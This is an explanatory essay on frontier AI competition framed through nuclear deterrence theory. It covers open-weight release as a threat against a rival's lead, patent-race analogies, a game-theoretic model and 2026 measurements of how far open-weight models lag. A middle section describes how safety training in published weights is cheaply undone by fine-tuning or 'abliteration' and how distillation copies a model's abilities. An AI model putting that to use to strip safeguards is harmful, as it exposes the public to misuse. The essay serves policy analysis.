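# Mutually Assured Destruction as an Analogy for Frontier AI Competition, and the Role of Open-Weight Models in Deterrence

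## Nuclear deterrence and open-weight models: the basic ideas

Under mutually assured destruction (MAD), each of two adversaries can destroy the other even after absorbing a first attack, so neither gains by attacking. The idea grew out of the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. Some writers on artificial intelligence now look for a similar balance among the companies and states that build the most capable AI systems. In one version, a leading developer could cancel its rivals' advantage by publishing its model for anyone to run.

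Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them proposes that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, an approach called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Critics of the analogy object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is a general-purpose technology that is hard to detect and largely in private hands. Hatz answers that the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because we can learn from why a nuclear idea doesn't apply to AI.

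### How deterrence works

Deterring someone means making them expect that an act will leave them worse off than holding back. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm afterwards, even if the act succeeds, as when a state threatens to bomb an invader's cities. Deterrence by denial persuades the other side that the act will not bring the gain it hopes for, as when a state fortifies its border.

The logic of punishment fits in one line. Let G be what the target expects to gain from the act, C the cost that retaliation would impose on it, and p the probability, in the target's own estimate, that retaliation will follow. The threat deters when

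p × C > G

If the gain is worth 10 and the harm from retaliation would be 1,000, the target is deterred if it thinks retaliation is more than 1% likely. If the harm would be only 40, it must think retaliation is more than 25% likely. Denial deters by reducing G, the gain. A target that expects the same harm whether or not it acts has no reason to hold back, so p is the amount by which acting increases the probability of harm.

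Deterrence depends on the target's own estimates of all these quantities. Boylan, Brennan and Kahn (1972) called it "in the final analysis, a psychological phenomenon" in *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"*, a paper written for the Pentagon. They quoted Harold Brown, a former Air Force Secretary, who had argued in 1969 that the damage an attacker considers unacceptable varies with what it stands to win. For example, damage that would deter a raid might not deter an attempt to conquer a continent.

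Credibility is another name for p, the degree to which the target believes that the threatener would carry out the threat. According to a 1976 study text for American officers (reprinted in abridged form in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, 2001), deterrence requires sufficient forces, the will to use them, and an adversary convinced of both.

Raising the threatened cost, C, can make a threat less believable and so lower p. All-out nuclear war is about the largest cost anyone can threaten, but a government that started one would probably be destroying its own country, and an adversary may doubt that it would. This was a long-standing objection to relying on mutual destruction. *Alternatives to Assured Destruction*, a companion paper by Boylan, Brennan and Kahn (1972), quoted an analyst who asked whether the United States would accept a hundred million dead at home to defend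 Taiwan or Berlin. Critics who raised this objection wanted forces that would leave the Soviet Union worse off than the United States after any war, which is closer to deterrence by denial than to deterrence by punishment.

The economist Thomas Schelling had a different answer, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance", as the defence analyst Henry Rowen recounts in Sokolski's collection *Getting MAD* (2004). Soviet leaders only had to see that an invasion of Europe could set off events that nobody controlled, even if they doubted that an American president would calmly choose ruin. A small p multiplied by an enormous C could still exceed G.

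### What MAD required

MAD required both sides to be vulnerable to destruction. A side that could shield its cities would lose much less in a retaliatory strike (a much smaller C), and might then be tempted to attack. Rowen reduced the doctrine to two rules, which were to target people rather than weapons and not to defend against the other side's weapons. The 1972 treaty restricting missile defences was consistent with the second rule, perverse as that rule sounds.

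It also needed a second-strike capability on each side, meaning forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. Without such forces, vulnerability is dangerous because whoever fires first may disarm the other, and each side has to worry that the other will try. By 1961 the United States had little hope of disarming the Soviet Union. That year the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that a pre-emptive American attack would severely damage only 42% of Soviet strategic attack forces. Burr (2020) points out in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* that the rest could still have inflicted massive destruction on the United States and its allies.

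The missile submarine, which first went to sea with Polaris missiles in 1960, was the purest second-strike weapon. Harvey Sapolsky, a historian of the programme, explains in Sokolski's collection that nuclear-powered submarines could stay submerged for months in millions of square miles of ocean. Their early missiles were too inaccurate to destroy hardened missile silos, so they could threaten only large targets such as cities. The Navy argued that this was a virtue because a force that could not disarm the Soviet Union gave Soviet leaders no reason to strike it first.

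Finally, each side had to know these facts about itself and the other, since a retaliatory force can't deter an adversary that doesn't know it exists. A side could also overestimate the other's forces. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's missile strength to press the West over Berlin, and Charles Fairbanks, another contributor to Sokolski's volume, writes that three or four years passed before the bluff became clear.

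Cold War practice was messier than these conditions suggest. According to Sapolsky, the US Navy could track Soviet missile submarines from the early 1960s, and so kept part of the Soviet second strike at risk without publicizing it. Soviet leaders never accepted that vulnerability was good, according to Rowen. Thomas Mahnken, reviewing a history of the period in Mahnken and Sarkar's *Book Review Roundtable*, cautioned that the gap between theory and practice may be "a yawning one". MAD as a condition is distinct from MAD as a policy, since the two countries could be mutually vulnerable while both were trying to escape it.

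### Where the doctrine and the acronym came from

The doctrine began partly as a way to limit a budget. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, declared in 1962 that in a nuclear war the United States should aim at enemy forces and spare cities. According to McNamara's aide William Kaufmann, the Air Force's bomber and missile command responded by asking for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara needed a standard for deciding how large a nuclear force was enough.

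Burr finds the "proximate origin" of the answer in a September 1963 conversation between McNamara and Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs. McNamara asked for "sufficient visible deliverable strength to destroy the Soviet Union as a viable society", which he defined as the loss of 30% of its population and half its industry. Fairbanks traces the term "assured destruction" to Pentagon studies by Glenn Kent, published between July 1963 and January 1964, which compared nuclear postures by American lives saved per dollar. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since both concern the Pentagon during the same few months. In December 1963, McNamara recommended 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

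The figures had no deep basis. By January 1968 McNamara thought the ability to destroy a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population would be enough to deter the Soviets. Kaufmann later called assured destruction "a white lie" and a device to fend off the Air Force.

Rowen notes that officials described assured destruction as a capability, not a plan for operations, and most American weapons pointed at military targets. "We never targeted cities," General Russell Dougherty, a former head of Strategic Air Command, told Air & Space Forces Magazine. But the 1961 war plan, as Burr describes it, covered almost every Soviet city of 50,000 people or more because they contained factories and rail yards, and the full attack would have killed an estimated 54% of the Soviet population.

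Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, opposed the policy of "assured destruction" and added the word "mutual" to get the acronym MAD, suggesting that the policy was mad. *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*, a Time article from the 1970s, credits him with the term, but its date is less certain. Some popular accounts give 1962, which is too early because McNamara's Pentagon took up the phrase "assured destruction" only in 1963. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives 1969, which is at least possible. Brennan objected on moral as well as strategic grounds, because the system was designed to kill millions of innocent civilians if it ever failed. He could accept such a posture for a time, but wanted governments to look for a way out of it.

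### What it means to publish a model

The AI models discussed here are stored as very large files of numbers, called weights or parameters. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the weights as determining a model's behaviour by setting how it prioritises different parts of its input. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's outputs improve. This takes enormous resources, but anyone with a copy of the resulting file has the trained model without having paid for the training.

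A closed model's weights stay on computers that its developer controls, and users send in requests and get back answers. The developer can watch for misuse, block an account, add filters, replace the model or switch it off. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to download. A user with enough hardware can then run the model privately, and the developer can't see how it is used.

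Developers of open-weight models publish the weights but usually keep back the training data and much of the code, so recipients can run and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. This distinguishes open-weight from open-source models, although people often use the terms interchangeably. Developers may also attach a licence forbidding certain uses, which is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues point to reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models even though the licence prohibited it.

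A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. It can delete the original file, but not the copies others have made, and it cannot make anyone install a corrected version. By contrast, a company can shut down a hosted service the same day.

The developer also loses control over safeguards. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is stored in the weights and can be undone by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. If enough of those examples show compliance, the refusals fade. Özcan and colleagues say this requires minimal cost and effort. They also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened safety training while adapting a model for harmless purposes. Any filters the developer ran on its own servers are not included in the download.

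People routinely remove the safeguards from open-weight models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel counted thousands of these "uncensored" or "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become, and concluded that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than models already available. Hundreds of abliterated versions followed. Researchers are working on weights that resist tampering and on ways to erase hazardous knowledge before release. Critics reply that these methods damage useful abilities or are too easy to get around. Petropoulos and colleagues think it is too early to write them off, but for now a developer that publishes weights should assume that a version without safeguards will also be available.

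Ability can also spread from a closed model through distillation, in which someone puts a great many questions to a strong model and trains another model on the answers. The second model can pick up much of the first one's ability at a fraction of the original cost, though it does not receive the weights. The operator of a hosted service may notice the traffic and cut it off, but nobody can do that once the weights are public.

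### The prize, and who is ahead

Much of the interest in deterrence among AI developers comes from the fear that one developer or state will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. In the inequality above, such an advantage is an extreme value of G, so deterrence requires a correspondingly severe or likely punishment. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point repeats a comparison of a state that alone has superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in every cognitive field) to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. It also gives reasons for doubt, including that broadly useful technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread through an economy.

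In early 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but this revolutionary weapon did not yet give it a decisive advantage. Its war plan called for dropping 133 atomic bombs on 75 Soviet cities. In a report that Burr published, a military panel concluded that even a perfectly executed attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union capitulate.

In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models are closed ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The leading laboratories have stronger models they have not released. The best open-weight models come from Chinese developers and are some months behind. Petropoulos and colleagues list DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, Mistral in France and Meta in the United States among the companies that publish weights. They also include OpenAI because of gpt-oss, though it keeps its flagship models closed.

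## The argument that releasing a model cancels a rival's advantage

Suppose an AI developer learns that a rival is about to pull far ahead. The developer can't stop the rival's work, but it can publish the weights of its own best model. Everyone else would then have something close to what the rival has, which would make the rival's lead less valuable. A rival that foresees this may decide that pulling ahead isn't worth the effort.

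Nobody seems to have spelled out this threat for AI in a forum post, essay or interview. People have defended open release as a way to spread power, and a law professor worked out a similar threat for patent races, but the AI version given here is a reconstruction. It needs six premises:

1. The rival's advantage rests on exclusive capability, meaning that its model can do things that nobody else's can.
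2. The published model is close to the rival's in capability, or better.
3. The people who download it can use it at scale.
4. Relative capability is what matters. The rival gains by being stronger than others, and not just by having a strong model.
5. The rival expects the release to follow if it goes ahead.
6. The release would cost the rival more than going ahead would gain it.

Premises 5 and 6 restate the condition for deterrence, p × C > G, with the release as the retaliation.

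Any of the six can fail. A rival whose advantage comes from its data centres, its customers or a government contract keeps that advantage after the release. Recipients may lack the hardware to run the model at scale, and people disagree about whether recipients could build on it. Whitfill, in a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested that a fast follower could use a leader's best model to train the next one and take the lead cheaply. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post from 2026, holds that outsiders can use such a model but not improve on it. Relative capability also doesn't always matter. A hospital with a model that reads scans well loses nothing when other hospitals get the same model.

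### Acts, threats and policies

A developer that publishes its weights changes what others can do, but it then cannot use release as a threat again until it trains a better model.

A threat to release a model succeeds only if the developer never has to carry it out. Both sides must be able to observe the condition that would trigger the release. "We will publish if you dominate the market" is too vague, and "we will publish if you train a much stronger model" is hard to apply when leading laboratories keep their strongest models private.

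A developer with a standing policy of openness publishes its work regardless of what its rivals do. This can't deter any particular act, because a rival faces the same release whether or not it holds back, but it can make a lead less valuable. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considered what would happen if developers routinely published their code and research, which goes further than publishing weights. Most of the remaining differences between developers would then come from access to computing power and data. More of them would be near the frontier, and a small group would be less likely to capture the benefits of advanced AI. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI in 2015, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in July 2026 for making "personal superintelligence" broadly available, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

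Bostrom also identified a drawback of close competition. If making an advanced system safe took six months of work after the system was otherwise finished, a developer with close competitors might have to give up its lead to do that work. With enough competitors, at least one would probably skip it.

The effect of a release also depends on who publishes the model. A leader gives away the best model available. If a runner-up publishes its slightly worse model, the leader keeps whatever margin it had. An insider, such as an employee who leaks the weights against the company's wishes, publishes the same model that gives the company its advantage, so the release works however far ahead the company is. It makes a poor threat, though, because an employee who announced the plan would lose access the same day. The risk of leaks and theft may still discourage a company from counting on a long lead.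 Whitfill thought theft of the weights was a likely way for a lead to end.

### Threats to publish in patent races

In *Publish or Perish* (2000), the law professor Gideon Parchomovsky described how a company could prevent a rival from getting a patent by publishing its own research. Patent offices grant patents only for inventions that go well beyond what is already public. Suppose one company is about to patent a chip 10% faster than the best on the market. If a competitor publishes a design that is only 5% faster, the 10% chip may no longer be enough of an advance to earn a patent.

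Parchomovsky modelled the race as a dice game. Two companies can each roll up to twice, at $1 per roll, and each roll yields 1 or 4 units of progress. A company needs at least 6 units more than what is public to get a patent. The patent is worth $20 to its owner and leaves the other company with nothing, but if a publication blocks it, the companies share the market and earn $8 each. The stronger company rolls a 4 two-thirds of the time and the weaker one half the time. Allowing publication cuts the stronger company's expected profit from $6.11 to $4.16 and raises the weaker one's from $2.39 to $2.50. Parchomovsky concluded that publishing is usually "self-defeating" for the company in front.

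The trailing company can also use publication as a threat. The threat is credible because the company would earn $8 by publishing and nothing by keeping quiet. If the two bargain on equal terms, the leader pays it $10 not to publish, and both end up better off than if it had published. Parchomovsky doubted that many companies would strike such deals, because a leader that paid one competitor might face demands from many others and couldn't easily tell which of them had anything to publish.

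Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000), in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, were less pessimistic about the bargaining. A trailing company can offer to withhold its article in exchange for a deal, and publish if the talks fail. But Lichtman and his colleagues expected few trailing companies to be able to make this threat, because American patent law at the time protected whoever invented first, and a company with a fair chance of catching up might spoil its own patent by publishing. They also found that a leader can persuade its rivals to give up by publishing, which makes the eventual patent less valuable or shows how far ahead the leader is.

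An AI developer could prove that it has something to publish more easily than a company with a secret invention, because rivals can test its model through the hosted service without getting the weights. In other ways its position is weaker. Publishing an invention during a patent race leads the patent office to refuse the patent, but publishing AI weights leaves the rival's model working as well as before. To cancel a rival's lead, the developer must also release a model close to the rival's best, whereas a small published advance is enough to block a patent.

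### What publishing costs the leader

Releasing a model could reduce the developer's own power more than its rival's. Suppose power is a share of total AI capability, and developer A has 100 units, developer B has 95, and the rest of the world combined has 50. If A publishes its model and everyone can use it fully, all three reach 100. A's share falls from 41% to 33% and B's from 39% to 33%, while the rest of the world's rises from 20% to 33%.

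| | Share before | Share after A publishes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.408 | 0.333 | −0.075 |
| B | 0.388 | 0.333 | −0.054 |
| The rest | 0.204 | 0.333 | +0.129 |

If A publishes its model, A loses more than B does, and the rest of the world gains everything they lose. If B published its model instead, A would lose 0.063 and B 0.060, so a runner-up can hurt the leader slightly more than it hurts itself. On this measure, publishing never benefits the publisher, because it raises other people's capability and leaves the publisher's own unchanged.

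Treating the rest of the world as one group may understate A's loss. If ten outsiders each reached 100, A's share would fall to one-twelfth. But few outsiders have the hardware to use a frontier model as fully as its developer does, which reduces the loss.

### A game-theoretic model of the decision

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, built a more general model of when competitors in an AI race would publish. They believe it is the first in which the players, who can be companies or countries, choose between open and closed release. Each player has a starting position, d, that includes the progress it makes by itself. Each then chooses a, which is 1 if it publishes its AI model and 0 if it keeps it closed.

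Publishing helps the publisher, because outsiders fix bugs, extend the model and improve the team's reputation, which makes recruiting easier. This benefit is δ. It also helps competitors, who can study the model and build on it. The benefit to player j when player i publishes is Δᵢⱼ. Player i therefore ends up at

μᵢ = dᵢ + δᵢaᵢ + Σⱼ Δⱼᵢaⱼ

where the sum runs over all the other players. Mladenovic and colleagues assume that the winner takes all, so players care about their margin over the best competitor:

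uᵢ = μᵢ − max μⱼ (over all j other than i)

A player should then publish if its own benefit, δ, is at least as large as the resulting rise in the position of its best competitor. For example, take players at 100, 95 and 50, and suppose that publishing gives a player 3 units. If the leader publishes, it gains 3 units but the runner-up gains 5, rising from 95 to 100, so the leader stays closed. If the player at 50 publishes, it gains 3 units and the leader might learn enough to gain 1. This narrows the gap between them by 2 units, so the player at 50 publishes.

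These numbers are only an illustration, but Mladenovic and colleagues reach the same general result. When everyone's models are closed, the players furthest behind have the most reason to open theirs, because their work is of little use to the leaders. This fits the current market, in which the leading American companies keep their flagship models closed and developers some months behind publish theirs.

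They also looked for Nash equilibria, sets of choices that no player would want to change alone. An equilibrium is certain if publishing benefits each player that publishes more than it benefits any competitor, and would benefit each player that stays closed less than it would benefit every competitor. Otherwise, checking whether there is an equilibrium in which anyone publishes is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast for large numbers of players, though standard software can handle a few. If players can choose any degree of openness from 0 (fully closed) to 1 (fully open), an equilibrium always exists. The researchers place publishing weights alone somewhere between the two extremes.

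The model doesn't include threats. All players choose at once, so nobody can respond to a rival's choice. Players also know exactly what everyone would gain from a release. Mladenovic and colleagues suggest that future work relax this assumption and study public statements that partly commit a player. Their model also leaves out revenue, misuse and the danger of the technology itself.

Their measure of success, the lead over the nearest competitor, also creates a problem for the release argument. Suppose B is at 120, A at 100 and the rest at 50. If A publishes its model, the rest rise to 100, but B still leads by 20, less whatever A gains from outside contributions. By this measure, a runner-up's release barely reduces the leader's advantage, so the release argument works only if the combined strength of everyone else matters.

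### Reasons to publish and reasons not to

Leading developers have seldom published their best models. In 2025, OpenAI announced that it would release its first open language model since GPT-2 in 2019 (Fortune, 2025). One reason is money. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, says OpenAI and Anthropic oppose open models because such models threaten the companies' very high valuations.

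Safety is another reason not to release a model's weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a model is harder to keep safe once its weights are public, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). One reason OpenAI gave for offering GPT-3 only as a hosted service was that it couldn't predict how people would use the model and wanted to be able to adjust access. Anthropic has also warned that authoritarian governments could use powerful AI to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people. If a company that believes this released the weights of its best model, those governments could use it too.

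Developers have some ordinary reasons to publish. Researchers like jobs where others can see their work. In an early email that Willison (2024) reproduced, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy for recruitment in the short and possibly medium term, but expected the company to become less open as it got closer to advanced AI. Bostrom notes that a company can also profit from giving away one product if doing so makes another product it sells more valuable, as when a software firm gives away a program and charges for support.

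A leader may also publish to keep others out. In October 2022 Sam Altman told OpenAI's board by email that the company wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that could run on consumer hardware, before a competitor did. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Willison (2026) quotes it. Altman thought such a release "helps discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and makes new efforts harder to fund. This is close to the strategy that Lichtman and colleagues described for leaders in patent races. It is also the closest thing on record to a leading AI company using publication against its rivals. But the plan was aimed at smaller newcomers, and the model would have been well below the frontier. OpenAI did not release an open language model until almost three years later.

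None of these reasons would lead a company to give up its best model in response to a rival's move. A company might do so if it feared losing the model to state seizure or being overtaken by a rival.

In the example above, A has a share of 0.408 if it keeps its model closed and 0.333 if it publishes. If seizure would leave A with nothing and publishing would fully protect it, A should publish once it thinks the chance of seizure is above about 18%.

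The risk of state control became concrete in 2026. In February the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline to drop its objections to uses of its model Claude involving autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. Officials said they might otherwise use government authority to force the company to comply, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The measures under discussion included the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to take certain actions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. The company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone, Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

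Publishing the weights would have been a strange response to either dispute. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's restrictions, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can do that. A release would have prevented the government from having exclusive access to the model, but Anthropic wasn't objecting to exclusive access. A release might also have been illegal. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the June order required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring the models to any foreign person, and Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest case for export controls. A company that fears seizure would have to publish before such an order arrived, and threatening to publish would give the government a reason to act sooner.

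On the simple measure of power, the fear of being overtaken does not justify publishing either. If B is going to reach 120 while A stays at 100 and the rest at 50, A will have a share of 0.37. Publishing would reduce that to 0.31. A company that expects to come second has a reason to publish only if it would lose much more than its position.

### When a large enough lead wins everything

Now suppose, as a crude version of a decisive strategic advantage, that any developer with more than 0.42 of total capability takes everything and the others get nothing. A and B each start with a capability of 100 and the rest have 50 combined, so the shares are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. B can raise its capability by some fixed amount or stay where it is. A can respond by publishing its model, which brings the rest up to a combined 100.

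| B's capability after the jump | B's share if A stays closed | B's share if A publishes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 0.41 | 0.34 | B gains a little and A has no reason to publish |
| 120 | 0.44, so B takes everything | 0.375 | The threat deters B |
| 140 | 0.48, so B takes everything | 0.41 | B jumps anyway but doesn't dominate |
| 150 | 0.50, so B takes everything | 0.43, so B takes everything | Publishing is useless |

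Below about 109, B stays under the threshold. Publishing would only shrink A's share, and B knows this, so B can gain ground in small steps. Between 109 and 133, B would win everything if A did nothing but would end up with less than its original 0.40 if A published, so the threat deters B. Between 133 and 145, B goes ahead because it does better than 0.40 even after a release, although A can still keep it from dominating. Above 145, B wins whatever A does.

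The boundaries depend on the assumptions. If B can choose exactly where to stop, its best choice is just under 109, where it has almost 0.42 without provoking a release. Any jump to a level between 109 and 145 would leave B worse off if A published, so the threat deters all such jumps. If instead B can only make one large jump and the threshold is 0.50, the threat does not deter it, because B needs 150 to win and would still have 0.43 there after a release.

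The argument depends on the premise that relative capability matters so much that a large enough lead wins everything. Without such a threshold, A is always better off keeping its model closed, so B has no reason to believe a threat to publish. If there is a threshold, then after B jumps to 120, A gets a share of 0.31 by publishing and nothing by staying closed. Publishing is then in A's interest, and the threat is believable for the same reason that Parchomovsky's trailing company was believable. The early American lead in atomic bombs was not decisive, and anyone who doubts that a lead in AI could be should also doubt the threat.

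Even where publishing is in A's interest, the threat deters B only if B is almost certain that A will do it. Jumping to 120 would take B from 0.40 to everything, a gain of 0.60. A release would then take B from everything to 0.375, a loss of 0.625. For p × C to exceed G, p must be above 96%. At the most favourable point in the range, just above the threshold, B must still think a release about 93% likely. A small chance of nuclear retaliation can be enough to deter, but a release is closer to deterrence by denial, because it mostly takes the prize away and leaves B only slightly worse off than if it had never tried.

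A must also notice that B has passed 109 and publish early enough for the rest of the world to put the model to use before B exploits its lead. If A doubts that it can do this, it might do better to publish before B moves. That would raise the level B needs for dominance from 109 to 145, but A would lose a sixth of its share. With these numbers, publishing early is worthwhile if A thinks there is somewhat more than a one-in-six chance that B will otherwise jump to about 120 and win before A can react. However, once A has published as a precaution, it can no longer use publication as a threat.

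A rival that works in secret may not give A the chance to do either. The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a writer who objects on these grounds to any comparison with mutual destruction. If the other side secretly builds an advanced system, switches it on and can control it, the writer says, "they win and you lose". In the example, B would go straight from 100 to 150, and A would find out only when its own model was too weak to matter.

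## What published weights give their recipients

Recipients of a published model get a file, and how much it helps them depends on the hardware they can run it on, what they can build from it, and how long the model stays close to the frontier. The examples so far simplified this by assuming that the rest of the world caught up with the publisher as soon as it released its model.

### What recipients can do with the file

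Recipients get a working model, pay only for the computing power to run it, and send none of their data back to the developer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists these benefits in its July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Some uses of published weights need so little hardware that a small group is nearly as well off as a large company. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before those fixes reach users, and GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each.

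Recipients can also train the model further, and Z.ai's own work suggests how much this can add. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and in August announced GLM-5.3, which has the same underlying model. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai's statement that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows the main run. GLM-5.3 can build complete software exploits by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first model able to do this was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced only months earlier. But Z.ai still had the data, methods and staff behind GLM-5.2, which outsiders who downloaded the model lacked.

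Published weights are also useful for distillation. A hosted service normally returns only text, but someone running the model can record the probability it gives to each possible next word, which gives a student model more to learn from. Distillation may copy some abilities better than others. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling from Anthropic, and The Decoder suggests that this may explain the uneven results of Moonshot's model Kimi K3. K3 comes close to the leading closed models on many general tests. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that K3 attempted 41 browser exploits and never managed to run arbitrary code on the target. The strongest models did so in 20 of 41 cases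 on average. Less effort on security training could produce the same pattern, so this is weak evidence about distillation.

The weights come without the training data, the methods or the people who developed them. The data and methods can be worth protecting even from readers who have no access to the model. When the nonprofit evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. It wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A company could publish its best model and still keep such information secret, along with its work on the next model.

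### Chips, and the case of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026 and planned to publish the weights ten days later. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model to date, according to Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026). Within 48 hours, requests had pushed Moonshot's computing cluster close to its limit. TechNode (2026) reported that the company stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions and reserved its capacity for existing subscribers. Moonshot had the weights, the methods and the staff, but not enough chips to serve everyone who wanted the model.

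K3's size makes it hard to run. At 4 bits per parameter, a common form of compression, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of K3 needs ten of them just to hold the weights, two more than a standard server has. At 8 bits per parameter, it would need twenty. A hobbyist with 32-gigabyte graphics cards would need 44 even for the compressed version.

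Most people would therefore use K3 through a company that hosts it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American, in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, that publishing the weights would let Moonshot use computing capacity that other companies had already built. He expected large hosting platforms such as Databricks to offer the model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a hosting company, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day by August 2026, twice the volume OpenAI handled for developers at the end of March. Fireworks may still have far fewer chips than OpenAI, because small models need much less computing power per token than large ones.

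A release doesn't create new chips, however. Demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A host that adds a newly published model must find computing capacity for it alongside everything else it runs.

Cost per task is less of an obstacle. AISI tested several models on long simulated attacks and estimated that a full-length run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. People without data centres can also wait for smaller models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

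### Using a model and improving on it

In 2016, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, was among the critics of OpenAI's plan to be open. These critics expected advanced AI to consist of clever algorithms that could leak, so that anyone with an open model "could be their own frontier lab". Advanced AI turned out to depend on enormous training runs. Alexander now finds open weights less frightening because recipients can use a model but can't improve on it.

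Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, give this some support. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took roughly 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, though Epoch marks that figure as speculative. Few recipients could pay for a run of that size, let alone a larger one. But catching up evidently takes much less compute than leading. Less than six months after GPT-5's release, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched it on Epoch's index of general capability (148.2 against 150.0) with about one-eleventh of the compute.

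Only some recipients, therefore, could become the fast follower that Whitfill worries about, which uses a leader's published model to train the next one and overtakes the leader. A hospital or a small company can only use and adapt the model it gets. A company like Z.ai, which CAISI says was worth $65 billion in July 2026, can train it much further, as GLM-5.3 shows, and so could a rival frontier laboratory. The recipients with the most chips are best able to improve on a leader's model, and the rival that the leader hoped to weaken is probably one of them.

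### How evaluators measure the lag

To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, evaluators give both the same tests, find the closed model that an open one matches, and count the months between their releases.

AISI did this for cyber capabilities with 70 short tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities and breaking cryptography. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could solve 18 of them, while the hardest eight needed an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

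AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated attack called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps across a corporate network of about 20 computers with no active defenders. It would take an expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. Combining its results, AISI put the open models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI had not tried to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly smaller.

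Other evaluators have measured more than cyber skills. CAISI tested V4-Pro in five domains and later gave GLM-5.2 a broad set of evaluations (CAISI, 2026). Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index and calculates, for each day, how far the best open-weight model then available trailed the frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates a lag from an index published by Artificial Analysis, a testing company. The newest estimate is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch published in October 2026.

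| Evaluator and date | Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | Five domains | DeepSeek V4-Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | Best available each day | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
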